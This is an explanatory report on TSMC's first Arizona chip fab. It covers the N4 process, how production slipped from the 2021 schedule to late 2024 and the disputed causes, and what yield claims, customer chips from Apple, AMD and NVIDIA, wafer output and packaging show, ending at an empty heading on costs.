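# TSMC Arizona's first fab and its delayed N4 production ramp

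## The plant, the N4 process and the planned dates

TSMC Arizona's first fab is a factory in Phoenix that makes computer chips for other companies. Its owner is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker. TSMC calls the site Fab 21 and this plant phase 1. The company announced the plant in May 2020, started construction in April 2021 and began volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, later than the date it gave early in construction. The reasons for the delay are still disputed, as are the plant's performance compared with TSMC's plants in Taiwan and the extra cost of its chips.

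The planned investment in the whole site has grown from US$12 billion to US$265 billion, enough for 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The second fab, which will make 3-nanometre chips, already stands. In October 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, expected volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report with a transcript of the company's earnings call.

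### What a contract chipmaker does

Companies such as Apple, AMD and NVIDIA design chips but own no factories to make them. They send their designs to a foundry, which manufactures chips for other firms. Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 to work only as a foundry. TSMC explains in its 2024 annual report that it never competes with its customers because it sells no chips under its own name. That year it made 11,878 different products for 522 customers. Because TSMC makes only its customers' chips, a new plant needs a customer that agrees to have a particular chip made there, as well as a finished building and working machines.

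A fab, short for fabrication plant, is a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres across (often called "12-inch" wafers). Machines build the circuits in layers by depositing a thin film, printing a pattern on it with light, etching away the unwanted parts and starting again. The process involves hundreds of steps and takes months. One wafer yields a few dozen very large processors or several hundred phone chips. Because chips vary in size, the industry measures a plant's capacity in wafers per month.

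TSMC first planned to process 20,000 wafers a month in Arizona, or 240,000 a year. That is about 1.4% of the roughly 17 million wafers a year that all its plants together could process in 2024. The share of its advanced capacity would be larger, since the 17 million include many wafers for older and simpler chips.

### The N4 process

A process is the full recipe for making a chip. It covers the machines, the materials, the order of the steps and the design rules, which set the smallest widths and spacings that a customer's circuit may use. TSMC gives each process a name such as N5, N4 or N3, and a lower number generally means smaller transistors and better performance for the same power. The number once tracked a real dimension on the chip but is now just a label, though people often read N4 as "4 nanometres".

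N4 is a refinement of N5, TSMC's 5-nanometre process, and belongs to the same generation. In TSMC's *Q2 2021 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021), Wei described it as "a straightforward migration from N5 with comparable design rules". A customer could therefore move an N5 design to N4 without starting over, and gain some speed, density and power efficiency. TSMC's later switch of the first fab from 5-nanometre technology to N4 was a modest upgrade.

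N4 was no longer TSMC's newest process when the first fab began volume production. The next generation, N3, was in its third year of volume production in 2024, according to TSMC's annual report for that year, and an improved version, N3E, had been in volume production since the fourth quarter of 2023. N2 entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, a year after the Arizona fab started.

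The first fab would have opened a generation behind TSMC's newest process even without the delay. In July 2021, TSMC still expected to open the fab in early 2024, but it planned to start N3 production in the second half of 2022. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, explained on a call that month that the first volume production of a new process has to take place close to the research fab, because engineers at both sites work on it together, and TSMC does its research in Taiwan. He expected the 5-nanometre family to be the most advanced process in high-volume commercial production in the United States when the Arizona plant opened.

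TSMC's older 5-nanometre technology brought in 37% of the company's wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2024, while its newer 3-nanometre technology brought in 9%, according to the *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024).

### From building site to chips for sale

A new fab goes through several stages before it earns money. Accounts of when the first fab "started" do not always agree, partly because public statements refer to different stages.

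Contractors first put up the steel frame and fit out the cleanroom, a hall with heavily filtered air, since a speck of dust can ruin a chip. They also install the systems that supply power, purified water, gases and chemicals. A fab can look complete from the road long before this work ends. At TSMC's second Arizona fab, builders had recently raised the last steel beam in April 2024, and TSMC's annual report for that year lists construction as complete but the facility systems as still being installed. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) put the arrival of the fab's machines in the fourth quarter of 2026. TSMC may have set that pace partly to suit demand, so the interval is not a reliable guide to how fast builders could work.

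The next step is to install the tools, as the industry calls chipmaking machines. Some print patterns, some deposit or etch material, and others inspect the result. At a ceremony for the first tools in Phoenix, TSMC (2022) showed equipment from six suppliers, including ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, and Applied Materials of California. Crews have to move each machine into the cleanroom without contaminating it and connect it to power, gases, chemicals and water. The supplier's engineers then calibrate it. This specialised work became the centre of the argument over the delay.

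Once enough tools are running to take a wafer through the whole sequence, the fab makes trial wafers, called engineering wafers. Engineers measure them, look for defects and adjust the machines until the results are stable. The Arizona engineers had a known standard to aim for because TSMC already ran the same process in Taiwan.

The foundry next qualifies the process, which requires test chips to meet its targets for performance, reliability and yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A customer then qualifies its own product by testing samples from the line before it accepts chips in quantity, and it may do so again when an existing chip moves to a new plant. Outsiders see little of this customer testing because the results belong to the customer. The closest public parallel is the qualification of a process, not a customer's chip. In TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing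 Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), Wei reported that N3E had passed qualification and would enter volume production in the fourth quarter of that year.

Volume production is the regular output of chips for sale. The manufacturer decides when to declare it, and no outside body certifies the date. TSMC's wording doesn't indicate a specific output level either. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC describes the first fab as entering "volume production" in the fourth quarter of 2024 on one page and "high-volume production" on another. Neither phrase means that the plant is running at full capacity. In July 2026, more than a year and a half after the declared start, Chen described the first fab as still ramping up its output.

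### What TSMC announced, and when

On 15 May 2020, TSMC announced its intention to build a 5-nanometre fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, at a total cost of about US$12 billion between 2021 and 2029 (TSMC, 2020). Construction was to start in 2021, with production "targeted to begin in 2024", though the company did not specify a quarter. TSMC also called supportive American investment policy crucial to the project, and the federal government later awarded it a grant.

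Construction started in April 2021, on what Liu later called "an aggressive schedule". Late that month, the first group of engineers hired in the United States reached Taiwan to train on the 5-nanometre process. In July 2021 Liu gave investors the most exact of the early timetables, with equipment starting to move in during the second half of 2022 and volume production of 20,000 wafers a month starting in the first quarter of 2024. In another statement that year, TSMC (2021) promised the same output "in 2024", without specifying a quarter.

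At a ceremony on 6 December 2022 for the arrival of the first tools, TSMC announced that the first fab would use N4 and would still begin production in 2024. It had also started building a second fab, for 3-nanometre chips, with production due in 2026. The estimated investment in the two fabs rose to about US$40 billion. Together they would make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or about 50,000 a month, two and a half times the capacity planned in 2020.

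On 20 July 2023, Liu told investors that the fab was entering a critical phase of equipment installation, that too few workers had the necessary skills, and that he expected N4 production "to be pushed out to 2025". Like the original target, the new one specified only the year. TSMC later narrowed it to the first half of 2025. The company gave that date in its 2023 annual report, and Wei repeated it on 18 April 2024, when he also announced that the fab had begun running engineering wafers that month.

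In December 2024, TSMC was still on track for mass production in the first quarter of 2025, in line with the revised schedule, according to a report carried by the Arizona Technology Council. On 16 January 2025, Wei told investors that the fab had already entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024 and that its yield was comparable to that in Taiwan. "We were able to pull ahead the production schedule," he said, as quoted in AZ Central's *TSMC chip production in Phoenix ahead of schedule* (2025).

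| TSMC's statement | Date given for production | The actual start, in the fourth quarter of 2024, against that date |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, May 2020 | 2024 | Within the year, in its last quarter |
| TSMC, July 2021 | First quarter of 2024 | Three quarters late |
| TSMC, 2021 | 2024 | Within the year, in its last quarter |
| TSMC, December 2022 | 2024 | Within the year, in its last quarter |
| TSMC, July 2023 | 2025 | Early, by at least part of a quarter |
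| TSMC, April 2024 | First half of 2025 | One or two quarters early |

### In what sense the plant was late

The first fab met the target TSMC announced in May 2020, which was to start production in 2024, though it started only in the last quarter. A target that covers a whole year is easy to meet, so the July 2021 target of volume production in the first quarter of 2024 is a better test. TSMC set that target after construction had begun and gave a date for the equipment and a monthly output with it, which suggests a working schedule more than a hope. The plant was about nine months late by that schedule, and in April 2024 it was only starting on engineering wafers.

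The releases of 2020 and 2022 give only the year 2024 for the start of production, and the one early statement that specifies a quarter gives the first. When TSMC announced the postponement, however, Fortune (2023) reported that the company had originally hoped to start manufacturing by late 2024. If that had been the first target, the plant would have met it with no delay.

Most of the delay seems to have come after the first tools reached Phoenix, not during construction of the shell. The tools arrived at the very end of the second half of 2022, the period Liu had set for them. The 2021 plan allowed 13 to 20 months between the first tools' arrival and volume production, but it took 22 to 24. The comparison is rough, because TSMC planned in quarters and half-years and some time may have been lost before the tools arrived, but the two ranges do not overlap.

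In its 2024 annual report, TSMC described the start of production as "earlier than scheduled", which is accurate only against the revised target. That target, the first half of 2025, was four or five quarters later than the 2021 schedule. Production started three quarters later than the 2021 schedule, and so one or two quarters ahead of the revised target.

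## Why production slipped: what TSMC, unions and workers said

When Mark Liu announced the postponement in July 2023, he attributed it only to a shortage of workers skilled in installing chipmaking equipment. He said TSMC would send experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers for a short time. Arizona's building unions objected to that plan, and other people later cited other causes, including permits and management. Nearly everyone who offered an explanation had a stake in it, and no published schedule shows how much of the delay each cause accounts for.

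TSMC was already seeking visas for Taiwanese engineers when Liu spoke. *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers* (Gordon, 2023) cites a late-June Nikkei Asia report that the company was in talks with the US government about faster visas for some 500 of them. A TSMC spokesperson confirmed that the company was bringing in specialists on temporary E-2 visas but had not decided how many. TSMC therefore used the shortage of skilled local workers both to justify the visas and to explain the delay to investors, which gave it a reason to stress this cause above others.

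### What tool installation demands

A large modern fab can hold 2,000 tools, each with an average of 50 connections to process and utility lines, according to a Semiconductor Digest report of a talk by Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at the fab builder Exyte. That comes to about 100,000 connections, though the first fab in Phoenix probably has fewer, because Blaschitz's example was a plant costing more than US$20 billion. A single ASML extreme ultraviolet lithography system, which prints the finest patterns, ships in 40 freight containers, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a Georgetown University policy brief.

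Pipefitters and electricians do much of the work, using the same basic skills as on a hospital or a power station but to much tighter tolerances. Some of the gases in a fab are toxic or catch fire in air, so the pipes must not leak, and they must be clean enough inside that no particles reach the wafers. Skilled tradespeople who are new to this are likely to work slowly at first and to redo some of their work.

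Few Americans had recently done this work on a large scale. Before TSMC's plant, the last major American chip plant had opened in 2013, according to *18,000 reasons it's so hard to build a chip factory in America* (Goodman, New York Times, December 2025). But the industry has a long history in Arizona. Motorola came in the 1950s and Intel has been expanding there since 1980, as Steven Zylstra, head of the Arizona Technology Council, a trade association, points out in *My View*, a reply to Goodman. *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers* (Shilov, 2023) described the problem more narrowly, as local workers' unfamiliarity with TSMC's requirements. Liu's statement fits either a general lack of skilled installers or a lack of installers who knew TSMC's methods.

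The timing supports Liu's account. Equipping a fab normally takes about a year, according to Shilov. Liu spoke seven months after the first tools arrived, when the critical phase was only beginning. TSMC then had at most eight months left to finish installing the tools and prepare the line for production in the first quarter of 2024.

### The unions' reply and the December 2023 agreement

The Taipei Times (2023) reported that the Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council, a coalition of unions, had 3,000 members on the site, about a quarter of the construction workforce. Local unions urged the immigration authorities to block the visas and accused TSMC of breaching the spirit and rules of the federal subsidy programme, according to Goodman. They also complained about safety and management on the site.

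TSMC presented the Taiwanese team as small and temporary. Five hundred people would have been about 4% of the 12,000 workers TSMC counted on site each day, and its spokesperson said the team would not affect those workers or the company's hiring in the United States. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona said C. C. Wei had told him the group was coming "to do some training", according to EMSNow's *TSMC delays US chip fab opening, says US talent is insufficient*. But the team also had expertise in building mechanical and electrical systems, according to the Nikkei report that Shilov cites. Union pipefitters and electricians ordinarily do that work, so the unions had some reason to expect that the visitors would do their members' jobs as well as train those members.

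Relations were poor in other ways. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said in July 2023 that he found President Biden's pledge to build the plant with union labour "painful", Gordon reported. In August the governor, Katie Hobbs, announced a voluntary safety agreement between TSMC and the state, with closer oversight by state inspectors and more training for foremen, according to the Taipei Times (2023). The Arizona Republic found that state inspectors had recorded few violations at the site, according to the Phoenix Chamber (2023). This gives the safety complaints little support, though inspectors do not see everything on a site with 12,000 workers.

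The two sides were still negotiating in September, as Razdan and Han, in *TSMC chip fab site in Arizona, touted last year by Joe Biden*, reported. They announced an agreement on 6 December 2023, which covered tool installation as well as construction. The joint statement, published as the Greater Phoenix Economic Council's *TSMC Arizona, AZBTC agree to workforce partnership* (2023), has four main terms:

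- The unions would try to recruit enough skilled workers for TSMC's contractors, and TSMC would help develop union training programmes.
- TSMC would be open with the unions about its safety assessments, audits, incident records and improvement plans.
- TSMC would focus on hiring in the United States, but it or its suppliers could employ foreign workers with specialised experience where "circumstances may require" it.
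- A joint committee would meet every quarter, and one meeting a year would forecast how many workers the project needed.

The statement sets no limit on the number of foreign workers. It describes the union workforce as highly skilled in building chip plants but also says the project may need specialists from abroad. That wording is consistent with both sides' positions, so the agreement ended the dispute without establishing how severe the shortage had been. Wei still cited a shortage of skilled labour in 2025, when he told President Trump that it would make TSMC's larger Arizona expansion very difficult to complete in five years, according to Fortune (2025).

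### Earlier slippage, permits and contracts

The project lost some time before any tools arrived. Nikkei Asia reported in February 2022 that construction was behind schedule because of labour shortages, COVID-19 and licensing requirements. Shilov wrote that builders finished the shell a little late, in the middle of 2022. A late shell would help explain why the first tools arrived only at the end of the period TSMC had set for them.

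Wei gave a fuller account of the permits in January 2025, at an event at National Taiwan University. He said every step in Arizona needed a permit and that, even after approval, the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, according to Reuters' *TSMC's US plant unlikely to get latest chip tech before Taiwan* (2025). He also described a lack of local regulations for building chip plants. TSMC paid for a team of experts to work with the local government, he said, and "we ended up establishing 18,000 rules, which cost us $35 million".

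Goodman contrasts Arizona with Taiwan, where TSMC and its suppliers build in dedicated industrial zones and generally need one permit from a central authority. In Arizona they had to deal with city, county, state and federal regulations and obtain thousands of approvals. Most of this burden is local. The federal Environmental Protection Agency issues less than 5% of environmental permits in the United States, according to *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. Zylstra calls the complaints overstated and says that Arizona has permitting teams dedicated to the chip industry. His association promotes the state's industry, but he is right that Intel and others have repeatedly built there under the same system.

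Wei was explaining why TSMC would find it hard to use its newest technology in Arizona before Taiwan, not the 2023 postponement. Liu did not mention permits when he announced that delay. Permits may well have slowed the whole project, but neither man said by how many months.

*TSMC in the US*, a Financial Times article, reports that TSMC's method of awarding engineering contracts caused friction and led to delays. If so, TSMC itself was responsible for some of the delay, and Liu left this cause out of his explanation.

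Gordon suggests that a weak chip market may also have contributed to the delay. On TSMC's July 2023 call, Wei forecast that revenue would fall by about 10% that year. He also said that TSMC could make enough wafers for AI chips and that the shortage was in advanced packaging, the later step of joining chips. TSMC therefore had less to lose from a late plant than it would have in a boom. This is a possible motive for patience, but there is no direct evidence that TSMC slowed the work on purpose.

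### Training, work culture and the lawsuits

Most accounts of life inside TSMC come from its own staff rather than from the construction crews. The American engineers who went to Taiwan from April 2021 trained for 12 to 18 months at TSMC's plant in Tainan, according to AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022). They were to return as process engineers, who keep the manufacturing steps within set limits. The earliest trainees could have finished before the first tools reached Phoenix, so the length of the programme does not explain the delay.

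Many of the American and Taiwanese engineers did not get on. Viola Zhou reported for Rest of World in 2024 that Americans complained of rigid and counterproductive hierarchies, while Taiwanese veterans thought their American colleagues lacked dedication and obedience. Gruber (2024) quotes the passage, in which Zhou puts the staff at about 2,200, roughly half of them from Taiwan. Gordon cites anonymous reviews on the employer-rating site Glassdoor that describe twelve-hour days and frequent weekend shifts. Liu responded to such complaints by saying that people unwilling to be on duty should not work in the industry. These accounts are good evidence of friction, since both Americans and Taiwanese describe it, but they do not show that it delayed the installation of equipment. The plant still reached good early yields, which an executive said in October 2024 were higher than those of comparable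 plants in Taiwan (Fortune, 2024).

One former employee's account suggests how management could have caused delays. David Amiri, a fire protection engineer and former Phoenix fire inspector, joined TSMC in June 2022 and told his supervisors that the sprinkler system had to be larger. He told Goodman that a Taiwanese manager dismissed his concerns because the company wanted to copy its Taiwanese design exactly. Amiri said an inspector for TSMC's insurer later demanded the change, which cost six figures. If this happened often, some of the trouble that TSMC attributed to American rules came from designs that did not meet them. But Amiri describes only one case and does not say how long the correction took.

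Current and former employees have also sued TSMC. Deborah Howington, a recruitment manager, filed the case in August 2024. IndustryWeek's *Taiwan Chip Giant TSMC Sued for Alleged Discrimination* reported 13 plaintiffs, and Goodman counted 28 in December 2025. They allege that TSMC favours East Asian and especially Taiwanese workers in hiring and promotion, and that others face a hostile workplace. They also allege that conditions inside the fabs are dangerous, and that TSMC regularly brought in workers from Taiwan when it could have trained local people. If a court accepted that last claim, the ruling would weaken TSMC's argument that a shortage forced it to look abroad.

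No court is known to have ruled on the substance of the case. In February 2025 a federal judge in California decided only which allegations could stay secret, according to Midpage's *Howington v. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co., Ltd* (2025). The judge sealed two paragraphs and left most of the disputed passages public. TSMC declined to discuss the suit with Goodman but said it was committed to a safe and inclusive workplace.

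A second proposed class action, filed in April 2026, alleges discrimination against women across TSMC's American operations. Yi-Nung Yeh, who filed it, worked for TSMC in Washington state from September to December 2025, well after the Arizona plant had started production. Her complaint includes an allegation about a manager's conduct in Arizona but has little bearing on the schedule. When HCAMag published *TSMC faces class action alleging systemic gender discrimination across US*, TSMC had not yet responded and the court had made no rulings.

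### How the plant compares with other fabs

The first fab took 42 to 44 months from the start of construction in April 2021 to volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024. TSMC's July 2021 schedule had allowed 33 to 35 months. VerWey used an industry database to measure the same interval for new fabs around the world. The figures in Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* start earlier, with permitting and design, and the Taiwanese average ends when the builder hands over the plant.

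| Fabs | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2010–2020 average (VerWey) | Construction start to production | 642 days, about 21 months |
| United States, 2010–2020 average (VerWey) | Construction start to production | 918 days, about 30 months |
| Taiwan, average (Exyte) | Permitting and design to handover | 19 months |
| United States, typical (Semiconductor Digest) | Permitting and design to start of wafer production | 38 months |
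| TSMC's first Arizona fab, as planned in July 2021 | Construction start to volume production | 33 to 35 months |
| TSMC's first Arizona fab, actual | Construction start to volume production | 42 to 44 months |

Wei's claim that the Arizona plant took at least twice as long as one in Taiwan is consistent with VerWey's average for Taiwan. That average includes many simpler plants, but size alone does not explain the difference. Taiwan's four largest new fabs between 1990 and 2020, each able to process at least 100,000 wafers a month, took an average of 731 days, or about 24 months.

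TSMC's 2021 schedule for the Arizona fab was already 12 to 14 months longer than the Taiwanese average, and the delay added about nine months. Because TSMC had planned for much of the general slowness of building fabs in the United States, that slowness cannot explain the delay by itself. Either the company underestimated it, or something went wrong that was particular to this project. The plant took about a year longer than even VerWey's American average.

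VerWey argues that permitting is part of why American fabs take longer, and he recommends faster reviews. But he measures from the start of construction, so his figures exclude time spent on the permits needed to break ground. Permits during construction could still add time, as could inexperience. Blaschitz of Exyte stresses inexperience, and says that Taiwanese builders can work from drawings with half the usual detail because they do the job every day. Exyte builds fabs and sells planning software as a remedy for delays, so it too has a commercial interest, but its account supports TSMC's on the value of experienced crews.

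### Causes of delay and causes of cost

TSMC's executives have often discussed the plant's delays and high costs together, although the causes only partly overlap. A plant's small scale, for example, can make its wafers more expensive without delaying its opening. On the July 2023 call, Liu attributed the higher initial cost of overseas plants to their smaller scale, higher costs throughout the supply chain, and a less developed supplier network. He discussed the shortage of installers separately.

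Wei's examples from January 2025 include both cost problems and causes of delay. TSMC shipped sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and trucked it to Arizona because American supplies cost far more. This affected the plant's operating costs, not its opening date. The US$35 million spent on rules was small for a project first budgeted at US$12 billion, so permits mattered more for the time they took. The labour shortage affected both cost and schedule. Wei said half of the construction workers came from Texas, and their relocation and housing added to costs.

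## What yield reports and shipped chips show

The delay raised doubts about whether TSMC could make chips as efficiently in the United States as in Taiwan. Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is the most direct measure of this. Processing a wafer costs about the same whether 60% or 90% of its chips work, so a low yield makes each good chip more expensive. TSMC does not publish its yields, so the public evidence comes from the products that customers have had made at the first fab and a few statements comparing the fab with Taiwan.

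### The yield statements from 2024 to 2026

The earliest yield comparison dates from September 2024, five months after the fab began running engineering wafers. Bloomberg's *TSMC's Arizona Trials Put Plant Productivity on Par With Taiwan* (2024) reported that trial production yields were similar to those at comparable plants in Tainan, southern Taiwan. Its source was one unnamed person familiar with the company. TSMC replied that the project was going as planned and did not comment on the yield.

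In October, while the fab was still in trial production, C. C. Wei told investors that the engineering wafers had "a very good yield", but he did not compare it with Taiwan's. A week later, Rick Cassidy, the president of TSMC's American division, said in a webinar that the share of usable chips in Phoenix was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. Hawkins (2024) reported this in *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan's in win for U.S. push*, citing a participant in the webinar. A TSMC spokesperson declined to comment directly on the claim.

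Some reports, including Morales's *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*, changed Cassidy's 4 percentage points to 4%. The two are nearly the same only when yields are close to 100%. A rise from 50% to 54%, for example, is 4 percentage points but gives 8% more good chips. Converting one figure into the other requires the underlying yields.

In January 2025, Wei made the first public statement about the fab's yield in volume production, saying that it was making N4 chips "with a yield comparable to our fabs in Taiwan" (quoted in Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC shares soar; company updates Phoenix chip production*). TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* also calls the yields "comparable", as do the background notes to *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*, a July 2026 release from the Arizona Commerce Authority, the state's economic development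 agency. The notes describe the whole period since late 2024 and give no new measurement, so they are weak evidence about the yield in 2026.

The change from "4 points higher" to "comparable" doesn't necessarily mean the yield fell, since an executive could reasonably call yields 4 points apart comparable. But the 4-point lead is a single second-hand figure from trial production, and neither TSMC's annual report nor Wei's January statement repeats it.

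Hawkins reported only the difference between the Arizona and Taiwan yields. The widely repeated figures of 92% for Arizona and 88% for Taiwan appear to have no primary source, so they are not reliable evidence of either yield. Someone may have added plausible numbers to match the difference.

### Why chip size matters

A large chip is more likely than a small one to contain a flaw. The simplest model of yield assumes that flaws fall at random across the wafer and that a single flaw ruins a chip. If A is the area of the chip and D is the defect density, the average number of flaws per chip is A × D. The probability that a chip has no flaws, and therefore works, is:

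Y = exp(−A × D)

Suppose two plants make the same 1 cm² phone chip, with yields of 90% and 86%. These figures are invented, but the 4-point gap matches Cassidy's. From these yields, the model gives each plant's defect density and its expected yield on an 8 cm² chip, about the size of the largest AI chips.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Yield on a 1 cm² chip | 90% | 86% |
| Defect density, per cm² | 0.105 | 0.151 |
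| Yield on an 8 cm² chip | 43% | 30% |
| Good chips from a wafer with 60 large chips | 26 | 18 |

A 4-point yield gap on the small chip becomes a 13-point gap on the large one, and Plant A gets over 40% more good large chips from each wafer. Two plants with similar phone-chip yields could therefore have very different yields on AI chips.

Chip size also complicates Cassidy's comparison. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) notes that most of Arizona's early output consisted of Apple and AMD chips of about 1 cm². Tainan was also making NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) of nearly 8 cm², close to the largest a lithography machine can print in one exposure. If Cassidy's figures covered everything the plants made, Arizona had the easier task.

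If Arizona and Taiwan both had a defect density of 0.1 per cm², the model would give a yield of 90% for a 1.05 cm² chip and 86% for a 1.5 cm² chip. A moderately larger average chip in Taiwan could therefore account for the whole lead Cassidy reported for Arizona. He was probably not comparing phone chips with the largest GPUs, because the gap at that defect density would have been about 45 points.

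Real yields on large chips are usually higher than this model predicts. Flaws tend to cluster, so more chips have none. Manufacturers can also sell chips that are partly defective. A GPU contains many copies of the same computing unit, so the maker can switch off the faulty ones and sell the chip with fewer units. The usable yield then depends partly on how many working units the product needs. No public statement about Arizona gives a separate yield for large AI chips.

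### Why a new plant can match an old one

It is plausible that the first fab matched Taiwan's yields so early. When a process is new, engineers have to find out which steps cause flaws and how to correct them. Patel and colleagues note that N4 had been in volume production in Taiwan for more than two years, so TSMC had already done most of that work and tuned the settings before the transfer. It could use the same types of machine and the same recipes in Phoenix.

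Experienced staff moved to Arizona with the process. About half of the plant's staff came from Taiwan, and many of the American engineers had trained in Tainan, where the plants used for the yield comparison are located. The early yields are therefore good evidence that TSMC can transfer a mature process to another country, but weaker evidence that the Arizona plant could bring up a new process without the same help from Taiwan.

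The yield statements omit the product, the number of wafers and the yield itself, all of which are needed to check them. The 2024 figures also come from trial production, when a plant runs fewer wafers and engineers can watch each one closely. Results can change once the line runs at full speed.

TSMC also had reasons to publicise good results. In October 2024 the US government had not yet finalised its US$6.6 billion grant to the company, and, according to Hawkins, Cassidy discussed possible further federal support in the same webinar. But TSMC's customers test the chips they receive and would soon notice if the plant performed much worse than its executives claimed.

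If a fab calculates yield only from the wafers it finishes, even an accurate figure leaves out those it scraps midway. In 2025 an outage at a plant run by Linde, which supplies gases to the fab, sent impure gas into the production line. Patel and colleagues report that TSMC had to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars, and add that the company runs its own gas systems in Taiwan.

### What Apple, AMD and NVIDIA have made there

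Customers' products provide evidence that does not depend on TSMC's own account of the plant. But announcements about them can refer to very different stages. Validation means sample chips have passed the customer's tests. A first wafer means the plant has started making the product, but not necessarily in quantity. Volume shipments are the best evidence, because a customer would not keep buying large numbers of chips that failed its tests.

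Apple's purchases are the clearest evidence of volume production. In October 2024, Morales cited earlier news that the plant was making the A16, the main processor of the iPhone 15. (TSMC's future A16 process is unrelated.) In January 2025, Shilov reported that the plant was also making the S9, an Apple Watch chip. That August, Apple (2025) called itself the factory's "first and largest customer".

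In February 2026, Apple (2026) expected to buy "well over 100 million" chips from the Arizona plant that year, significantly more than in 2025. In October, when it announced the suppliers for its latest phones, Apple put the year's output at more than 100 million chips, for products including the iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch. That figure was still partly a forecast, since more than two months of the year remained.

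The total is a limited measure of the plant's importance to Apple. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) points out that one device can contain several of these chips. Apple also does not say which processors it counts or what share of its supply comes from Phoenix. Still, an order of this size is strong evidence that the plant makes working chips in large numbers.

The evidence for AMD is less direct. In April 2025, AMD announced the "successful bring up and validation" in Arizona of its fifth-generation EPYC server processors (AMD, 2025). Bring-up means that a chip has powered on and passed initial tests, as TechSpot explains about another AMD processor. In December 2026, AMD was still describing its fifth-generation chips in Phoenix as brought up and validated, according to GeekRadar. Its plan to increase production there was for the sixth generation, which will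 use a 2-nanometre process and so will not come from the first fab.

Other reports suggest that AMD has gone beyond validation. Shilov's January 2025 report listed a desktop processor from AMD's Ryzen 9000 series among the products in production. Patel and colleagues list AMD's compute chiplets, small chips that AMD combines into a larger processor, among the products that make up most of the plant's early volume. AMD has therefore probably received chips in quantity, but it has not published a number comparable to Apple's.

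In October 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Phoenix to sign the first US-made wafer for Blackwell, a generation of NVIDIA's AI chips. NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* presented the wafer as a sign that Blackwell had "reached volume production", but one wafer cannot show that. NVIDIA also wrote that the wafer still had to go through layering, patterning, etching and dicing before it became finished chips.

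Nine months later, the plant had produced some of the first GB300 chips, a later product in the Blackwell family, according to a report in the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times cited in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026). Neither Saleem nor NVIDIA gives a quantity. These reports show that the first fab can make very large AI chips, but not how many it makes or how many of them work.

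### How many wafers the plant makes

Shilov put the fab's production at about 10,000 wafers a month in January 2025, half of what TSMC originally planned. The Commercial Times expected capacity to reach 30,000 a month by the middle of that year. It is unclear whether the plant reached that level, and TSMC has not given a current figure for the first fab. On its website, TSMC says only that the Arizona site "will" produce tens of thousands of wafers a month, a figure that includes the later fabs.

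Apple's total allows a rough estimate of the plant's monthly wafer output. A wafer holds about 640 chips of 1 cm², and about 576 of them would work at a yield of 90%. At that rate, 100 million chips a year would take about 14,500 wafers a month. If the average chip were half that size, with the same defect density, Apple would need only about 6,700. Smaller chips for watches and other functions could bring the average size down, so the true number may lie between the two. With AMD's and NVIDIA's wafers added, the plant may well have passed 10,000 a month, but Apple's total does not show that it has reached 30,000.

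### Why some chips still go to Taiwan

Before a chip can go into a computer or phone, it needs a package that protects it and connects it to the circuit board. AI processors need advanced packaging, which also joins several chips into one part. NVIDIA uses a TSMC method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), in which GPU chips and stacks of fast memory sit side by side on a thin layer with very fine wiring, so data moves quickly between them.

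TSMC's advanced packaging capacity was still mainly in Taiwan in August 2026, so NVIDIA's chips from Phoenix had to be flown there for packaging, according to *美银数据* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site ITHome. The flights were therefore not a sign of poor wafer quality in Arizona. Some of the chips may return to the United States after packaging, because Foxconn has built a base for GB300 servers in Houston and Wistron has set up a server assembly line in Dallas, according to Saleem.

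TSMC plans to do advanced packaging in Arizona eventually. It began early construction of its first plant for this work there in 2026, according to GeekRadar, but its December announcement did not specify which chips the plant would handle or when. Until such a plant opens, TSMC can make the main silicon for an NVIDIA processor at the first fab but cannot finish the processor on the same site.

Apple intends to use a different packaging plant. Amkor, which packages and tests chips for other companies, is building a US$7 billion facility in Peoria, near Phoenix. The plant is not yet running, although some accounts describe Apple's Arizona chips as already going there. Construction of its shell began only in 2026, according to Apple's October announcement. The Phoenix Business Journal reported that the first phase is due to be completed in mid-2027 and production is due to start in early 2028.

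Apple did not say in its October announcement where its Arizona chips are packaged in the meantime. The most likely location is an existing plant in Asia, where most of the industry's packaging capacity is.

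## What the chips cost: estimates, prices and TSMC's accounts

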